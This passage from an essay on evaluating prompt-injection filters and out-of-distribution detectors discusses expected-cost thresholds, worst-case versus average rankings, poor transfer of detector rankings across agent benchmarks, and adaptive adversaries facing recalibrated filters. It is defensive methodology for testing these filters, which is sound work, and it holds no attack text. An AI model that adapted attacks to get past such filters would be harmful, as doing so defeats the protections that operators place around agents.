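expected cost per input = π × (cost of a miss) × (1 − TPR) + (1 − π) × (cost of a false alarm) × FPR

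Suppose π, the share of prompts that are attacks, is 1%, and a missed attack is as bad as 50 false alarms. In 10,000 prompts, the frozen A misses 40 of the 100 attacks and flags 990 of the 9,900 harmless prompts. Those errors are equivalent to 40 × 50 + 990 = 2,990 false alarms. Having no filter would be equivalent to 5,000.

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) puts the two costs on one scale, where a false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c. In this example, c is 1/51, or about 0.02. If a detector's scores are calibrated, the best threshold is c, so the company should flag any prompt with more than about a 2% chance of being an attack.

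Accuracy is the special case where c is 1/2 and both errors count equally. With 1% attacks, choosing by accuracy would mean having no filter, because that is 99% accurate and neither A nor B reaches 99% in any of the three modes. Flores and colleagues surveyed papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was still the most common metric for two-class classifiers at two of them.

If the attack share is unknown, an operator can set each error's cost in inverse proportion to how common its class is, as *Intrusion Detection Using Cost-Sensitive Classification* (2008) describes. The expected cost then reduces to k × (1 − TPR) + FPR, where the operator chooses the constant k. But this assumes that each missed attack costs more when attacks are rarer, which an operator may have no reason to believe.

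The harm from a false alarm also depends on what it interrupts. An AI agent may call several tools to finish one task, and Liu counts the task as blocked if the detector flags any of the tools' harmless outputs. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the harmless outputs in AgentDojo, which would have blocked 59.8% of the tasks.

### An average or a worst case

The company still has one cost per mode for each filter. It can average each filter's costs, weighted by the share of the time it expects each condition to hold, or compare the filters by their highest cost. The table uses weights of 80% for familiar prompts, 10% for a new source without labels, and 10% for a new source with labels.

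| Cost per 10,000 prompts | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In distribution | 349 | 599 |
| Frozen, on a new source | 2,990 | 1,198 |
| Recalibrated | 699 | 999 |
| Weighted average | 648 | 699 |
| Worst case | 2,990 | 1,198 |

A does better on average, but B does better in the worst case. An operator who can tolerate a bad month would probably go by the average. One whose filter must prevent even a single failure has more reason to go by the worst case.

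The average is sensitive to its inputs. B would have the lower average if labels took longer to arrive, so that the filter ran frozen on new sources more than about 12% of the time. B would also have the lower average if a miss counted as less than about 30 false alarms. These weights can't change which filter is better within any one mode, because the better filter there is at least as good on both TPR and FPR. They affect the average because A's disadvantage when frozen includes many false alarms, while its advantage in the other modes is entirely in caught attacks.

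An operator who is unsure how heavily to weight each kind of error can repeat the calculation at both ends of a plausible range. Flores and colleagues do something similar for detectors whose threshold can still be adjusted. The ordinary Brier score amounts to an average loss over every value of c from 0 to 1, including many that are unrealistic for a given use, so they derive a version that covers only a chosen range.

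The same conflict occurs with real detectors. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo et al., 2026) tested seven detectors of unfamiliar images on seventeen datasets. Each detector uses a model such as CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a written description, to flag images that don't fit the dataset's class names. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images that four of the detectors missed when their thresholds flagged 5% of familiar ones. The last two rows leave out one dataset that overlapped with the unfamiliar images.

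| Familiar images | MaxLogit | MCM | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-1K (photographs) | 75% | 61% | 96% | 47% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 2% | 23% | 2% | 2% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 61% | 98% | 0% | 38% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 65% | 83% | 39% | 89% |
| Mean of 16 datasets | 51.3% | 55.8% | 34.9% | 36.5% |
| Worst of 16 datasets | 100% | 98% | 96% | 89% |

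Mahalanobis has the best mean and NegLabel has the best worst case. None of the detectors is safe everywhere, since even NegLabel misses 89% in its worst case.

Mahalanobis's lead in the mean is also fragile. The researchers sort the datasets into five families, such as fine-grained photographs and drawings. Counting each family equally, instead of each dataset, cuts the lead from 1.6 points to about 0.5. The worst case is also a weak measure, because it depends on a single dataset and can only get worse as testers add more.

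### Do rankings carry over?

Choosing a detector by its benchmark results only makes sense if the ranking of detectors stays roughly the same elsewhere. In the image study, it often didn't. For example, MCM beats MaxLogit on ImageNet-1K but loses to it on birds.

De la Jara and colleagues explain this by what each detector measures. MaxLogit measures how strongly an image matches its closest class name, and MCM measures how far that match stands out from the rest. If one image's matches with three classes are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20, and another's are 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, MCM gives both the same score, while MaxLogit scores the first higher. Bird photographs differ from unfamiliar images mainly in the strength of the match, which MCM doesn't measure. The thresholds were reset for each dataset, so moving them again wouldn't improve detection at the same false-alarm rate.

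Replacing CLIP with two newer models changed which of five detectors was best in 7 of 13 comparisons, and few of these were near-ties. *SABRE* (2026) found a more extreme reversal between natural photographs and tissue images, with several of the leading detectors falling below chance on the tissue images.

Liu used Kendall's τ to measure how closely tests agree in ranking prompt-injection detectors. Without ties, (1 + τ)/2 is the share of detector pairs that two tests rank in the same order.

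| Ranking of 15 detectors by | Tests compared | τ | Pairs in the same order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TPR at 1% FPR | BIPIA and AgentDojo | 0.01 | about 50% |
| TPR at 1% FPR | AgentDojo and τ-bench | 0.28 | about 64% |
| FPR at the default threshold | AgentDojo and τ-bench | 0.67 | about 83% |

AgentDojo and τ-bench both simulate AI agents that use tools, but detectors performed very differently on them. Prismor caught 72.2% of the attacks in AgentDojo and 15.2% in τ-bench, while Sheltron caught 20.1% and 95.2%. The ranking of detectors by false-alarm rate was much more stable between the two, but false alarms on ordinary text did not predict it. ProtectAI v2, for example, flagged 1.2% of business emails and 66.9% of the harmless tool outputs in τ-bench. An operator can therefore learn something useful about false alarms from another agent's data, but needs attacks from their own setting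 to compare detection rates.

The argument for using several metrics predates these detectors. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tested 30 language models under the same conditions, using seven kinds of metric on 16 core tasks. Models had previously been tested on an average of only 17.9% of those tasks, so many comparisons between them were impossible. Accuracy correlated strongly with robustness to changes such as typing errors. Yet measuring accuracy alone would have missed that the third most accurate model on a set of questions about stories fell from 72.6% to 38.9% when the researchers altered the text.

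Some of the disagreement between tests comes from how well prepared each model is for each test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 language models on 24 benchmarks, first as released and then after training every model on the same examples for each benchmark. The training raised average agreement between benchmarks from a τ of 0.52 to 0.76. This resembles the choice between A and B, because the best model as released may not be the best after adaptation. But each benchmark had at least 1,000 training examples, so the result may not hold for ten labels. Also, none of the models was a detector that had to meet a low FPR.

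Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, propose making this transfer the main criterion. They call it predictive validity, the correlation between systems' ranks on a test and their ranks on data outside it. In a competition for AI agents, the correlation between public and hidden rankings was 0.69 for 20 teams on one track and −0.13 for 13 teams on another. The second figure is very weak evidence because it is compatible with anything from −0.64 to 0.45. The first is better evidence, and on that track the ranking mostly held while the average score fell by 11.3 points.

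Rankings sometimes carry over, but nobody can assume they will for a new pair of tests. Boglioni and colleagues' partial correlations also support this caution, since they changed sign from model to model.

### Objections to reporting several figures

A developer with twenty figures can advertise only the best three. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) compared 13 forecasting methods on 13 datasets. By choosing four datasets, a typical number in such papers, they could make any of six methods look best and put any of ten in the top three. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) describes the same danger in choices of design and analysis.

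The danger comes from choosing which figures to publish after seeing the results. Roque and colleagues also found that using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%. Publishing more figures therefore helps, as long as the developer commits to the full list beforehand.

*SHELF* (2026), a synthetic benchmark for bibliographic tasks, made such a commitment when testing whether it ranks models in the same order as two natural collections do. A version of the task would pass only if the rank correlation was at least 0.6 and its interval lay above zero, and three of four versions had to pass against both collections. *SHELF* set this rule before running three of the versions and states that the results for the fourth were already known.

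Much of the choice of modes follows from what will happen after release. A company that will never label new data can leave out recalibration, and one that serves programmers needs to test on harmless prompts about code and security. The choice of datasets and weights is still somewhat arbitrary, as Mahalanobis's shrinking lead shows. Publishing the result for each dataset lets readers apply their own weights.

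Adaptive tests are the hardest to justify on cost because they require skilled people. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that language models have made these tests even harder to carry out. Attackers may send any text, people often find better attacks than automated searches do, and companies may change a system without announcing it, which makes a result impossible to repeat.

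In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) run the same automated attacks on every image classifier, which makes the results comparable. They also invite outsiders to submit tailored attacks, especially where the automated ones show signs of overestimating robustness. A prompt filter could be tested both ways, with the standard attacks for every new version and a tailored test for major ones.

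Even a test without an adversary can be hard to repeat. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared its own rankings of language models with published ones. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks but 0.25 on four where answer format affected the score. Only three models appeared in both sets, so each correlation is very coarse, but the contrast is a reason to publish exact prompts and settings.

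An operator who needs one number can calculate the detector's expected cost in their own deployment. This depends on what share of their inputs are attacks and how much each kind of error costs them. The developer doesn't know these values, but can publish the TPR and FPR for each mode so that operators can do the calculation in a spreadsheet.

Averaging ranks is a worse way to get one number. Zhang and colleagues cite an argument that rankings combined from many tests behave like elections, where a minor change can alter the result. In the invented example, A's average rank over the three modes is 1.33 and B's is 1.67. If we add two poor filters that rank last in distribution and after recalibration but between B and A when frozen, A's average rank becomes 2 and B's stays at 1.67. B now leads, although nothing about A or B has changed, including their average costs.

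### An adversary facing a recalibrated detector

Results from separate modes don't show what happens when two conditions hold at once. The company might test recalibration on ordinary attacks and run its adaptive test on the frozen filters. Neither test would show how well the recalibrated filters detect an adaptive adversary's attacks, because recalibration changes the scores or the threshold that the adversary has to beat.

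The combined test follows the order of events. The tester recalibrates the filter with a fixed number of labels, lets the adversary adapt to the recalibrated filter, and then measures TPR on the new attacks and FPR on separate harmless prompts. Suppose, again with invented figures, that adaptation lowers the TPR from 0.88 to 0.30 for A and from 0.82 to 0.60 for B, while the FPR stays at 0.01. The costs are then 3,599 for A and 2,099 for B. If most attackers adapt, A is no longer the better choice even when labels are available.

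Testing every combination would be impractical, so the operator has to choose the ones it expects to encounter. One common pair, an unseen source and a fixed threshold, can be tested without an adversary. As Biswas points out, the *Gate AI* evaluation does this by setting a single threshold at a low FPR and leaving out one dataset at a time.

### Rules for reporting

1. Fix the modes, datasets, thresholds and any rule for combining results before scoring the test data. Report every planned result, and name the modes that nobody ran.
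2. Freeze the data splits and publish them, after removing duplicates. The harmless examples that set the threshold should come from a different source than any reference data, given what Tehabsim and colleagues found.
3. Search the detector's training data for the test inputs. If the training data are secret, say so. A search for exact copies misses paraphrases, so it gives only a lower limit on the overlap.
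4. Give TPR and FPR together for each mode and dataset, with AUROC and the number of attacks and harmless inputs. Keep different shifts apart, as Shire and Kim do with changes of subject and changes of format.
5. Repeat the training with several seeds and the recalibration with many draws of labelled examples, and give intervals that cover both.
6. For adaptive tests, publish the adversary's limits and the attacks, with the exact version of the detector.
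7. Test again when the detector, the model it reads or the source of its inputs changes.

The size of the test set limits how precise these results can be. After recalibration, A leads B by six points. If the company measured this lead on two separate samples of 100 attacks each, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −4 to 16 points, so B could be the better filter. With 1,000 attacks in each sample, it would run from about 3 to 9 points. Testing both filters on the same attacks usually narrows the interval, while variation between draws of labelled examples widens it.
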